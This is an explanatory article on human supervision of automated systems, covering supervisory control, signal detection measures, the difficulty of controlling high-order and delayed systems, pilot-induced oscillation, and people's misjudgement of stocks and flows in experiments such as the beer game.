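# Human Limits and Risk Tolerance in the Supervision of Complex Automated Systems

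## What does it mean to supervise an automated system?

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a computer runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do operators of power stations, refineries, ships and factory robots. The name comes from an analogy with a workplace supervisor, who gives staff a general instruction, lets them work out the details and receives a summary from them. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) draws this comparison, and followed a meeting of specialists on how to study the new kind of job. Their field, human factors, studies the fit between people and equipment, and since the Second World War it had concentrated on people who operated the controls by hand.

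### Three ways to hold an altitude

In manual control, the pilot makes the corrections that keep an aircraft at its intended altitude, say 35,000 feet. *Manual Control I*, a 2011 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, draws this as a loop. The pilot sees that the aircraft is off its altitude, works out a correction and moves the control. The aircraft responds, and a sensor sends the new altitude back to the display. Gusts keep pushing the aircraft off its altitude, so the pilot has to keep correcting it.

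Engineers say that the person or machine that does this comparing and correcting "closes the loop". Under supervisory control, the computer closes the loop. The pilot enters 35,000 feet and engages the autopilot, which reads the altitude sensor and moves the control surfaces. The pilot checks it occasionally, enters a new altitude when air traffic control asks for one, and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. Under full automation, the operator can no longer disconnect the system, and the lecture's diagram shows the operator with a display but no control.

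Sheridan and Hennessy gave a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the computer has its own sensors and its own means of acting on the world, and it responds to new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. The broad definition also includes a computer that condenses raw data into a display, or turns a short command into detailed actions without checking the result. The two can look identical to a pilot, who sees and acts through the computer either way. A pilot who wrongly believes that the computer is checking its own results has less reason to check them.

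Sheridan and Hennessy describe a range of supervision. At the simple end, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. At the other end, one supervisor and one computer may direct many lower-level controllers, each performing its own task.

Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier proposed a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Critics found a single scale too crude, since a machine can take over one part of a task and leave the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages, as STS Roundtable summarises it: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An altitude warning tone automates the first two, while an autopilot holding altitude automates all four within one narrow job. The paper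 starts from the observation that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot using an autopilot has a different job from one flying without it, and being good at flying without an autopilot does not guarantee being good at the new job.

### The parts of the supervisor's job

Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's job as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. Small adjustments during monitoring happen quickly, an intervention sends the supervisor back to give new instructions, and learning changes the plan only over long intervals. In *Automation*, Sheridan counts six functions because he treats diagnosing a problem as a separate task. This distinction is useful because people often know that something is wrong well before they know what it is.

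The middle of this cycle is where supervision tends to succeed or fail, and it helps to cut it finer. Suppose the autopilot holding 35,000 feet begins, with no alarm, to let the aircraft sink. The pilot then has five things to get right:

- Monitoring: looking at the altimeter often enough for the descent to be visible at all.
- Detecting: recognising that the reading is more than ordinary wobble.
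- Diagnosing: working out whether the cause is a bad sensor, a mistyped altitude, a disengaged autopilot or something else.
- Deciding: choosing to wait, to reset the autopilot or to disconnect it.
- Taking over: flying the aircraft by hand, competently and at once.

Any of the five steps can fail even when the others succeed. A pilot can check the altimeter regularly and miss the drift, or notice the drift and blame the wrong instrument. A pilot can also get every step right until the last and then fly badly from lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation". The chance of failure also compounds across the steps. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 59% of the time.

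Some of the difficulty of supervising an automated system comes from the arrangement itself, whoever the supervisor is. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because many automated parts act semi-independently, no supervisor can be aware of everything at once, and even one who had all the relevant information might be unable to weigh it. The division of labour can also leave people with the less clear-cut cases. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities triggered the main safeguards electronically, while human operators handled the follow-up and managed the less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

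### Two meanings of "high-order"

People call automated systems "high-order" in two different senses, and an argument about supervision can go wrong if it switches between them.

The strict sense belongs to control theory. For simple systems, the order is the number of integrations between the operator's input and the quantity under control, where to integrate is to keep a running total over time. If u is the input, y the controlled quantity and K a constant, the first three cases are:

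| Order | Relation | What a steady input produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | y = K·u | A fixed position | A mouse pointer |
| First | y = K∫u dt | A steady rate of change | A tap filling a bath |
| Second | y = K∬u dt dt | A steady acceleration | Pushing a heavy trolley with little friction |

When an operator lets go of a first-order control, the movement stops, but with a second-order control it continues, so the operator has to push the other way and must begin before the object reaches its target. Vehicle controls are often of a higher order. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture's example of a submarine, three integrations separate the angle of the diving planes from the depth: the angle builds up a pitch rate, which builds up a pitch angle, which builds up a change in depth. A pilot controlling an aircraft's altitude by hand deals with much the same structure.

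Control theorists also define order more generally, to cover systems that are not plain chains of integrations. Wolfram's *SystemsModelOrder*, a software reference page, gives the order of a continuous-time model as the number of integrators it contains. Stanford's *State-space systems* (2001) equates order with the dimension of the system's state, which is the number of values needed to describe the system's condition at a given moment.

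Even in this strict sense, a higher-order system is not always harder to control. In a plain chain, each added integration brings another 90 degrees of phase lag, which is how far a system's response trails behind a repeating input, measured as an angle, according to a companion lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Order and lag therefore rise together in a chain, but other systems can have a high order and little lag. In *Characteristics That Make Linear Time-Invariant Dynamic Systems Difficult for Humans to Control*, Seyyed Mousavi, Zhang and colleagues had 55 volunteers use a joystick to keep one object on a screen lined up with another. Each of five groups had different equations linking the joystick to the object. Lag predicted difficulty much better than order did. By the end of 40 one-minute trials, people using a third-order system with little lag were doing about as well as people using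 a second-order one.

Used loosely, "high-order" means that an automated system has many interacting layers. Sheridan and Hennessy call this complexity. They say it grows with the number of levels, the number of subsystems at each level, the time information or commands take to travel, uncertainty about how subsystems affect one another, and how tightly the subsystems are coupled. They also offer what they call conjectures about how complexity affects a supervisor, and observe that the layers tend to hide one another's activity. This is efficient while everything works, but it makes the system's state very hard to assess when something breaks.

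Evidence about one sense does not necessarily apply to the other. A joystick experiment like the one above has a single input, the error is always visible and nothing ever fails, so it provides evidence about manual skill but little about how well people notice that one layer of software has stopped communicating with another. An autopilot removes the strict kind of difficulty for as long as it works, because entering a new altitude is equally easy whatever the order of the aircraft's equations. Conversely, a network of software services may respond immediately to every command and still be impossible to diagnose.

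The two senses overlap in two ways. Delay causes problems in both, and a pilot who disconnects the autopilot returns to controlling a high-order system in the strict sense, perhaps after hours of not doing so. Experiments on manual control therefore apply directly to taking over from automation, but understanding how people monitor, detect and diagnose requires other evidence.

### Telling a fault from normal operation

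Detecting has the best-developed mathematics of the five parts of the job. An altimeter reading always fluctuates, so the pilot has to judge whether a deviation comes from a fault or from turbulence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, classifies each such judgement as one of four outcomes.

| | Supervisor reports a fault | Supervisor reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
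| **Fault present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No fault** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model behind the table. Each time, the observer has some amount of evidence, which might be how wrong the reading looks. Normal operation produces a bell-shaped spread of evidence, faults produce a second, higher spread, and the two overlap. The observer reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a cut-off.

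Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two spreads in standard deviations; at zero the observer cannot tell faults from normal operation at all. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the two spreads. A negative c means a readiness to report faults, and a positive c means a reluctance. Both come from the hit rate (the share of faults that the observer reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of normal readings that the observer reports as faults):

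d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the area under the curve lies to the left of its centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 93% lies to the left of the point 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, so z(0.9332) is 1.5.

Stanislaw and Todorov's own worked case has a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50. So d′ = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00, and c = −(1.50 − 0.50)/2 = −0.50. This observer tells faults from normal operation fairly well and leans towards reporting them. Call this person supervisor A, and compare two invented colleagues:

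| Supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9332 | 0.3085 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.6915 | 0.0668 | 2.00 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.6915 | 0.6915 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

B and C catch the same share of faults, about 69%. But B can tell faults from normal operation as well as A can and wants more evidence before reporting one, while C is guessing. A manager who counted only missed faults would treat B and C alike, and would probably choose the wrong remedy for one of them. More training in what a fault looks like might help C, but a lower penalty for false alarms would make more sense for B.

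Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize much of the research on sustained attention for relying on the hit rate alone. The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved. Remedies designed for a change in criterion would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had dropped.

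A strict criterion can be reasonable. An observer can adjust it to suit the payoffs of hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, and the rarity of faults also matters. If one reading in a thousand is faulty, supervisor A will raise about 308 false alarms per thousand readings and B about 67. Many employers would prefer B, even though B is more likely to miss the fault.

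The formulas separate sensitivity from criterion cleanly only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as particularly doubtful. Simple yes-or-no reports are not enough to test either assumption. Supervision can pose a more awkward problem because false alarms may be very few. The z-score of zero is minus infinity, so d′ cannot be calculated for an observer who never raises a false alarm unless the data are corrected. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that when false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks just like lost sensitivity.

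### Two claims about supervisors

A common view is that people are generally unsuited to supervising automated systems because they watch poorly, miss the problems they are watching for, and cannot take over properly when they do notice one. But Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 that, for most complex processes, the human supervisor was thought to be far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the equations and goals for such cases. Both views could be right if people are good at improvising but bad at waiting for something to go wrong, which is a reason to test the first view separately for watching, noticing and taking over.

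The other claim is that differences in risk tolerance, the amount of risk a person is willing to accept in pursuit of a goal, affect how safely people supervise. If so, it makes sense to look for the effect in the criterion, because accepting risk should not by itself make a fault harder to tell from turbulence. The direction of the effect is uncertain, though. A risk-tolerant pilot might put up with a suspicious reading for longer, but might also be quicker to disconnect an autopilot that may be working properly, which is itself a risk.

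## Why are high-order systems hard for people to control?

A supervisor who disconnects the automation has to control the machine by hand. The difficulty depends partly on the machine's order, which is strictly the number of integrations between the operator's input and the machine's output. The usual design rule, as taught on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that zero-order and first-order controls suit people about equally well and that designers should avoid anything higher. The rule works for most simple machines, but mainly because higher order usually brings more lag.

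### One late switch, order by order

A volume slider is a position control (zero-order), the hoist button on a crane is a velocity control (first-order), and a thruster on a spacecraft is an acceleration control (second-order). Steering a car is also second-order, because the angle of the wheel builds up a change in heading, which builds up a sideways movement. An aircraft's ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll it, are third-order when the pilot uses them to move sideways onto a runway's centreline. They set a rate of roll, which builds up a bank angle, then a change in heading, then a sideways shift.

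A single timing mistake shows the effect of the extra integrations. Suppose an operator wants to move an object some distance and bring it to rest. A full push on the control produces a speed of 1 m/s in a first-order system, an acceleration of 1 m/s² in a second-order system, and a jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of 1 m/s³ in a third-order system. The operator ends the first phase of the plan 0.3 seconds late, then gives every later phase its planned length.

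| Order | Plan | What the late switch leaves | Effect ten seconds after the plan ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Push for 2 s, release | An offset of 0.3 m | Still 0.3 m |
| Second | Forward 2 s, back 2 s | A drift of 0.3 m/s | 3 m from the drift alone |
| Third | Forward 1 s, back 2 s, forward 1 s | An acceleration of 0.3 m/s² | 15 m from the acceleration alone |

The third-order plan ends with a leftover acceleration of 0.3 m/s², which moves the object 15 m in ten seconds (½ × 0.3 × 10²). It also ends with a leftover speed of about 1.2 m/s, which adds 12 m over the same period. On a zero-order control, the same lateness would only make the object arrive 0.3 seconds late.

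A third-order error is hard to see early, which delays the operator's correction. An object that looks still but is accelerating at 0.3 m/s² moves only 15 cm in the next second. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, people follow changes in position best, then velocity, then acceleration. The correction also takes a series of pushes in alternating directions, and the operator can mistime any of them.

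### The crossover model

Gusts and moving targets require continuous correction, which a single planned manoeuvre cannot provide. Engineers trying to describe that correction in an equation had an obvious difficulty, which is that people change their behaviour to suit the machine. McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965), in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, called the human pilot "enormously adaptive". The crossover model gets round this by describing the person and the machine together. People adapt in such a way that the pair behaves much the same whatever the machine. From the error on the display to the resulting movement, the pair acts roughly like

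w · exp(−τs) / s

Here 1/s stands for one integration, exp(−τs) for a pure delay of τ seconds, and w for how strongly the pair responds. The pair moves towards the target at a speed equal to w times the error τ seconds ago. If w is 3 per second, an error of 1 m produces a closing speed of 3 m/s after the delay.

The formula describes behaviour around the crossover frequency, w, at which the response is as large as the error. When an error oscillates at f radians per second, the response is w/f times as large as the error, so slow errors get a response larger than themselves and fast errors get a smaller one. Stability depends on what happens at the crossover frequency. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lu concluded that performance and human control behaviour are both most sensitive to changes in the machine around that frequency.

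The phase margin measures how close the pair is to instability. Its derivation has four steps:

1. One integration makes the response trail the error by 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle, at every frequency.
2. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of fτ radians. At crossover that is wτ radians, or about 57.3 × wτ degrees.
3. If the total lag reaches 180 degrees, each correction arrives half a cycle late, when the error has already reversed, and so adds to the error. At crossover the response is as large as the error, so the oscillation sustains itself.
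4. The phase margin is the lag still available before that happens: 180° − 90° − wτ, which is 90° minus wτ in degrees.

If w is 3 radians per second (about one cycle every two seconds) and the delay is 0.3 seconds, wτ is 0.9 radians, or 52 degrees, which leaves a margin of about 38 degrees. If the delay is 0.45 seconds, wτ is 77 degrees and the margin is only about 13 degrees. With the longer delay, the system is still stable, but it will overshoot and swing several times before settling.

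The slower operator can recover the 38-degree margin by responding less strongly, with w at 2 radians per second, but this increases tracking error. When a target wanders slowly, the remaining error is roughly f/w of its movement, so lowering w from 3 to 2 makes the error 50% larger. Delay therefore forces the operator to choose between sluggish control and oscillation. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that intermediate gains (response strengths) give the lowest error.

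### Why extra integrations demand anticipation

If the person and machine together must behave like a single integration near the crossover frequency, the person has to compensate when the machine has more or fewer than one integration. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* sets out the first three cases below, and the fourth follows from the same algebra. K is a constant.

| Machine | What the person has to do, apart from the delay |
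|---|---|
| Zero order, K | Keep moving the control for as long as an error remains |
| First order, K/s | Respond in proportion to the error |
| Second order, K/s² | Respond to the rate at which the error is changing |
| Third order, K/s³ | Respond to the acceleration of the error as well |

A boat with almost no drag behaves much like a double integrator. An operator who docks it by pushing in proportion to the remaining distance keeps pushing forward all the way to the dock, arrives at top speed and overshoots. Pushing more gently does not solve the problem. The two integrations already produce 180 degrees of lag, so any additional delay makes the combined system of operator and boat unstable at every gain.

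The operator has to use the closing speed as well as the distance. One workable rule is to subtract the distance the boat will cover in the next second from its distance to the dock. If the boat is 4 m from the dock and closing at 5 m/s, the result is −1 m, so the operator should already be pushing backwards. In the algebra, responding to the rate multiplies the machine's 1/s² by s and leaves 1/s, the single integration in the crossover model. Engineers call this anticipation "lead".

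A triple integrator has 270 degrees of phase lag. Responding to the error's rate recovers at most 90 degrees, which leaves 180 before the operator's own delay is added, so the operator and system together are still unstable. The operator also has to anticipate from the error's acceleration, which people perceive least well. Pilots often avoid this problem by splitting the task. To line up with a runway, a pilot picks a heading that will reach the centreline, then a bank angle that will produce that heading. Each inner task has a lower order, but the pilot has to watch several quantities.

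Anticipation also takes time. MIT OpenCourseWare gives delays of roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds for tracking with zero-order and first-order systems, and 400 to 500 milliseconds for second-order ones. The delays of 0.3 and 0.45 seconds in the calculation above come from these ranges. An extra integration hurts control because it adds lag to the machine and because the operator takes longer to supply the anticipation that would offset that lag. People can make at most about two corrections a second.

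According to the lectures, pilots also dislike having to generate lead and rate second-order and higher systems poorly. Such systems need almost constant watching, which leaves less attention for anything else. This is a serious problem for someone who has just taken over from automation, because they may still have to work out what went wrong.

These calculations probably overestimate how well a supervisor who has just taken over will perform. The crossover model assumes a linear operator who gives the task full attention, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare, the assumption of linearity holds best for highly trained people or random inputs. A person who has been watching for hours may be out of practice, and a failure may have changed the machine's behaviour.

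### Early experiments with third-order systems

In *Performance of Human Operators Under Various System Parameters*, Akashi and Mahmood (1965) tried to find how much lag a person can cope with. They tested five operators at the University of Kansas: two pilots who also drove, two ordinary drivers and one person who did not drive. The operators controlled a system with the transfer function K/(s²(Ts + 1)), which has two integrations followed by a further lag whose length depends on T. The system is third-order by the general definition, though it is not a chain of three pure integrations. Akashi and Mahmood chose it because an operator could not stabilise it by responding only in proportion to the error.

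The operators used a stick to keep a vertical line near the centre of an oscilloscope screen while a mixture of six sine waves moved it. Their score was the share of a minute that the line spent outside a set distance from the centre. Each operator generally tried 25 combinations of T and K, the machine's sensitivity.

Raising either K or T made the task harder. Over the range tested, combinations with the same product of K and T gave roughly the same score, so a machine with twice the lag had to be half as sensitive to be equally manageable. The limit could be abrupt. One operator could keep the line under control with T at 0.2 seconds but not at 0.3. At 3 radians per second, that change adds only about 11 degrees of lag, but the operator had almost no margin left.

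The operators also moved the stick in different ways. An amateur pilot gave it frequent pulses of nearly equal size and length, and adjusted their rate to the error. The non-driver used it much like an on-off switch. A professional pilot with 3,000 flying hours came closer to the smooth, proportional responses of a linear controller. Experience may explain the difference, but this compares only single individuals.

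Young and Meiry (1965), in *Bang-bang aspects of manual control in high-order systems*, found that many operators tend to switch between extremes when controlling some high-order systems. They had people stabilise a moving flight simulator that behaved like an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless someone keeps correcting it. The stick allowed any strength of push, but the operators used it in an on-off fashion. For some systems with more lag than a double integrator, a three-position switch gave better control than the stick.

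Using a switch instead of a stick may have helped because operators no longer had to decide how hard to push, only when. Giving up fine control need not slow them down. When force is limited, the fastest way to move a double integrator from rest to rest is to push fully one way and then fully the other. The operator still has to time the reversal. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², an object moving at v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to stop. At 2 m/s, the operator should reverse the push 2 m before the target, and reversing 0.3 seconds late uses up 0.6 m of that distance. The switch may also have helped because it reaches full force faster than a stick.

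For a double integrator, the points where the operator should reverse the control form a line on a graph of error against its rate of change. With a third integration, acceleration matters too, and the line becomes a surface. Yasui and Young (1967), in *Manual time-optimal control for high order plants*, used such a surface to study manual on-off control. The crossover formula poorly describes someone who controls a system this way, and Young and Meiry proposed a simple on-off model instead.

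### Pilot-induced oscillation

A pilot's corrections sometimes add to the oscillation they were meant to stop. MIT OpenCourseWare attributes this to high gain combined with large lags or delays in the control loop, and illustrates it with footage of the F-22 and Gripen fighters and the Space Shuttle.

The phase margin explains how the oscillation can start. A pilot with a delay of 0.45 seconds and w at 3 radians per second has a margin of 13 degrees. If a gust close to the ground makes the pilot respond about a sixth more strongly, w rises to 3.5 and the margin falls to zero. The aircraft then swings back and forth about every 1.8 seconds, because each correction arrives so late that it drives the next swing. If the pilot corrects even more strongly, w rises again and the swings grow.

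Extra delay in the aircraft has the same effect. Another 0.1 seconds in the flight computer or the control surfaces reduces the margin by 17 degrees at 3 radians per second, which is more than this pilot had. "Pilot-induced" is therefore a slightly unfair name, since the same pilot with the same habits might be stable in an aircraft with less delay. Easing off the controls may feel wrong at the time, but according to the model it lowers w and restores the margin, provided that the aircraft does not need constant correction to stay in the air.

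### Is the problem order or lag?

The joystick experiment by Seyyed Mousavi and colleagues could separate the effects of order and lag because it used systems other than plain chains of integrations. Two of the five groups controlled systems of the same order but with very different lags, because in one system the object first moved the wrong way before following the joystick. Reversing a car often involves similar dynamics.

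| System | Order | Eventual lag at high frequencies | Error in the last five of 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 90° | Low |
| Higher order, similar lag | 3 | 90° | Low |
| Higher order, more lag | 3 | 180° | Somewhat higher |
| Starts in the wrong direction | 2 | 270° | Highest |
| Higher order, most lag | 3 | 270° | Highest |

In the second and fourth rows, the second-order system that started in the wrong direction was clearly harder to control than the third-order system with little lag, the reverse of what the usual rule predicts. The two systems with the most lag were about equally hard, although their orders differed. The evidence for the middle row is weaker, because its differences from the two easiest systems did not reach the conventional 0.05 threshold (p = 0.098 and 0.093).

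The usual rule still holds for a chain of pure integrations. In the experiment, "order" meant the number of internal states, and none of the five systems contained a pure integration. When an operator centred the joystick, the object returned to the middle of the screen, so nobody faced the endless drift of the late-switch example. Designers go wrong when they apply the rule to other systems by counting states and ignoring lag.

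Average error fell with practice in every group, by at least 42% between the first five trials and the last five. The group whose object started in the wrong direction improved most. That group still seemed to be improving at the end, so more trials might have narrowed the gap between systems.

The researchers also estimated how each person controlled the object by fitting a model that separated anticipation of the target from reaction to visible error. People's reaction delays averaged between 233 and 310 milliseconds, depending on the group, and showed no apparent trend with practice. Anticipation did improve, as volunteers learned to move the joystick early enough to offset the object's lag. In four of the five groups, the timing of the object's movements improved significantly more than their size.

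Lag also limited this learning. All five groups ended up anticipating about equally well at frequencies where the systems had little lag, but the groups with the two most sluggish systems did much worse at higher frequencies. This supports the view that lag is what people struggle with, and helps explain why.

The practice gains may not carry over fully to real vehicles. The target made the same movements in all 40 trials, speeding up gradually from a standstill to one cycle every two seconds, so volunteers could learn both the target's movements and the machine. A pilot cannot rehearse the next gust. In chemical plants and other processes with delays of minutes or hours, operators also get far fewer chances to learn from their corrections.

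### Displays that do the anticipating

If operators struggle to anticipate what will happen, a computer can do some of the anticipating and show them the result. A preview display shows what the target will do next, much as headlights show a driver the coming bend. A predictive display shows where the machine is heading, for example by drawing its expected path. A quickened display replaces the present error with an estimate of the future error.

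The simplest quickened display shows

q = e + T × (rate of change of e)

where e is the real error and T is how many seconds ahead the display looks. If a boat is 4 m from its dock and closing at 2 m/s, a display with T at one second reads 2 m. The operator has only to push in proportion to the reading, as with a velocity control. At frequencies well above 1/T, the added rate term cancels one of the boat's two integrations, so the boat and display together behave like a first-order system. If the operator then holds the reading at zero, the real error shrinks by about 63% every T seconds. A third-order machine needs another term for the error's acceleration. The order of the machine itself has not changed, but the operator no longer has to supply all the lead.

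A quickened display can, however, hide the system's actual state. A boat 4 m from the dock and closing at 4 m/s gives a reading of zero, the same as a boat safely at rest beside it. This reading is fine for deciding how to push the boat, but poor for knowing where it is. A predictive display that keeps the present position on the screen avoids this problem but gives the operator more to read.

Every prediction also depends on assumptions, a weakness that MIT OpenCourseWare points out. The simple formula above assumes that the present speed will continue for T seconds, but a gust or a change of course can change it. Rates of change are also sensitive to sensor noise, and a third-order machine's acceleration term makes this worse. More elaborate displays use a mathematical model of the machine, which may be wrong after a fault. For instance, if a control surface jams and the pilot has to take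 over, the display could still predict the path of an undamaged aircraft.

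## Why do people misjudge slow and delayed processes?

An object controlled by a joystick responds within a fraction of a second, but someone running a refinery, a reservoir or an electricity grid may wait minutes or hours to see the effect of a decision, and has often made several more by then. These operators usually have time to think, so quick reactions matter much less than they do for a pilot. They still make similar mistakes to a pilot's. They correct too strongly, do not wait for the result, and then have to undo the correction.

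### A tank that keeps filling

A stock is any quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a tank or the heat in an oven. Its flows are the rates at which it fills and empties. The water level in a tank is the starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Level at the end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
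| 1 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 150 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 150 |

The inflow falls throughout, but the level rises for three minutes because more water still enters than leaves. It stops rising when the two flows are equal, and falls only in minute five.

Feedback means that the level in turn affects the flows, for example when an operator closes a valve because the tank is too full. If the valve is at the far end of a long pipe, a change might take three minutes to reach the tank. An operator who wants to reduce the inflow by 10 litres a minute closes the valve by that amount, sees no change, and does the same again after one minute and after two. When the first cut reaches the tank, two more are already in the pipe, and the inflow ends up 30 litres a minute lower instead of 10. If the operator then reopens the valve in the same way, the level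 starts to swing up and down.

### Reading the level from the flow

Many well-educated people cannot work out how a stock changes, even without any delay or feedback. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students in a class at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. All the students had taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

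Finding when the store is fullest takes no arithmetic. The store fills while the "entering" line is above the "leaving" line, so it is fullest where the lines cross. But 29% of the students chose the minute when the gap between the lines was widest, which is when the store was filling fastest. Another 17% thought the graph did not contain the answer.

In a later experiment, 282 students drew the number of people in the store over time. Each saw one of eight pairs of flows, some as simple as two constant rates. Only 54% drew a curve of the right general shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow (inflow minus outflow). Cronin and colleagues call this assumption that a stock, here the number of people in the store, follows the same pattern as its flows the correlation heuristic. Someone who applied it to the tank above would think the level was falling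 from the start and might open the valve further.

### Forgetting corrections already under way

John Sterman of MIT studied delay with a board game about supplying beer. Four players act as a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place orders of their own, which take at least three or four weeks to arrive. Every case in storage costs a player $0.50 a week, and every case owed to a customer costs $1. Shoppers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from week five on, which is the only outside change during the game.

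*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987, a working paper published in a journal in 1989) analysed eleven games with 44 players. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, while a simple ordering rule using the same information would have cost $204. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because Sterman tuned the rule to this pattern of demand and they did not know it in advance. Orders rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks. The swings grew along the chain, and factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average to meet a demand of eight.

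Sterman found that a short formula described most players well:

orders = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × orders under way)

Here *a* is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of goods ordered but not yet delivered that the player takes into account, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The average value of *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two-thirds.

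A low b causes over-ordering. Suppose a player is 30 cases short, tries to make up 65% of the shortfall each week, and waits three weeks for deliveries. If b is 0, the player orders 19.5 extra cases in each of the three weeks, for a total of 58.5, nearly twice the number needed. If b is 1, the extra orders are 19.5, 6.8 and 2.4, for a total of just under 29. One factory player in the experiment had an a of 0.65 and a b of 0. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock and hardly any demand for them. Sterman compares such a player to a still-hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes.

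After the game, players sketched what they thought shoppers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and blamed the shoppers for their losses. This mistake makes it harder to learn from experience, because someone who blames erratic shoppers will try to forecast demand better. But a player who ignores orders that haven't arrived yet would order too much even with a perfect forecast.

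Uncertainty about demand does not fully explain the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how demand would vary, and the swings persisted. The players still could not be sure what the others would do, but Sterman had found the same errors in a one-person game, described in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*. The player ordered capital equipment for a simulated economy, with full information and no time limit, and still produced large cycles.

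Sterman acknowledges that real managers are unlikely to forget their own orders. The more plausible problem is that each firm cannot see what its competitors have on order. The same problem could arise in a control room if two operators, or an operator and a computer, each correct the same fault without knowing what the other has done.

### Slow crews and old reports

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer used a simulated forest fire to study two kinds of delay separately. Participants acted as fire chief and sent crews around a map on a computer screen. In some conditions the crews were slow to act, and in others their reports reached the chief late.

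Slow crews and late reports call for much the same correction. Suppose a fire doubles in size every ten minutes and the map shows four hectares burning. If the crews need ten minutes to get there, or if they get there at once but the map is ten minutes old, they will meet an eight-hectare fire, so the chief should send enough crews for eight hectares. Brehmer found that people learned to allow for slow crews by sending more of them early, but coped badly with late reports. This is probably because they could watch a crew crossing the map but could not see that the map was out of date. A chief who assumes the map is current may conclude that the crews are doing a poor job.

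The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and Ute Reichert used a much simpler task, in which participants had to control the temperature of a cold store by hand. Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, call the system simple because one setting controls one temperature, and dynamic because the temperature changes even when nobody touches the control. A new setting takes effect only after a delay.

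Many participants set the control according to the current temperature. When the store was too warm, they turned the cooling up, saw little change and turned it up again, until the store became far too cold and they reversed the process. In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner describes people who then invented rules, such as that odd-numbered settings worked differently from even ones. Like the beer players who blamed imaginary shoppers, they looked for a cause outside their own timing. Professional experience does not reliably prevent this mistake. When airline pilots tried a computer version of the task, slightly under 30% adapted to it and reached the target.

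The swings in the cold store and the beer game have the same cause as the swings of the boat in the last section, where the operator pushed in proportion to the remaining distance. In each case, the person responds to the current error and doesn't account for the effects that earlier actions will still have.

### A limit of the mind or of the task?

Cronin and colleagues tried to make the department-store problem easier in several ways, mostly without success:

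- They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12 and presented them as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written list. Between 47% and 69% of students identified the fullest minute. The bar graph did best, but its lead over the line graph could have been chance (p = 0.07).
- They replaced the store with a bathtub or with two cars on a road, where the stock was the distance between them. Neither version helped reliably.
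- They told some students that they could leave early if they got everything right. On the first attempt, 16% of them identified the fullest minute, compared with 19% of students without this incentive.
- They first asked students to count the people in a store that ten people entered and five left each minute. Nearly half got this wrong, and most of those answered "5, 5, 5, 5, 5" instead of "5, 10, 15, 20, 25".

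These results make it unlikely that carelessness or trouble with graphs is the main explanation, but some of the tests were weak. The bathtub and car experiment had only 47 students in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the incentive experiment, students were also told which answers were wrong and could try again, and more than 80% had found the fullest minute by the sixth attempt. Because the graph never changed, they may have been ruling out minutes one at a time rather than learning.

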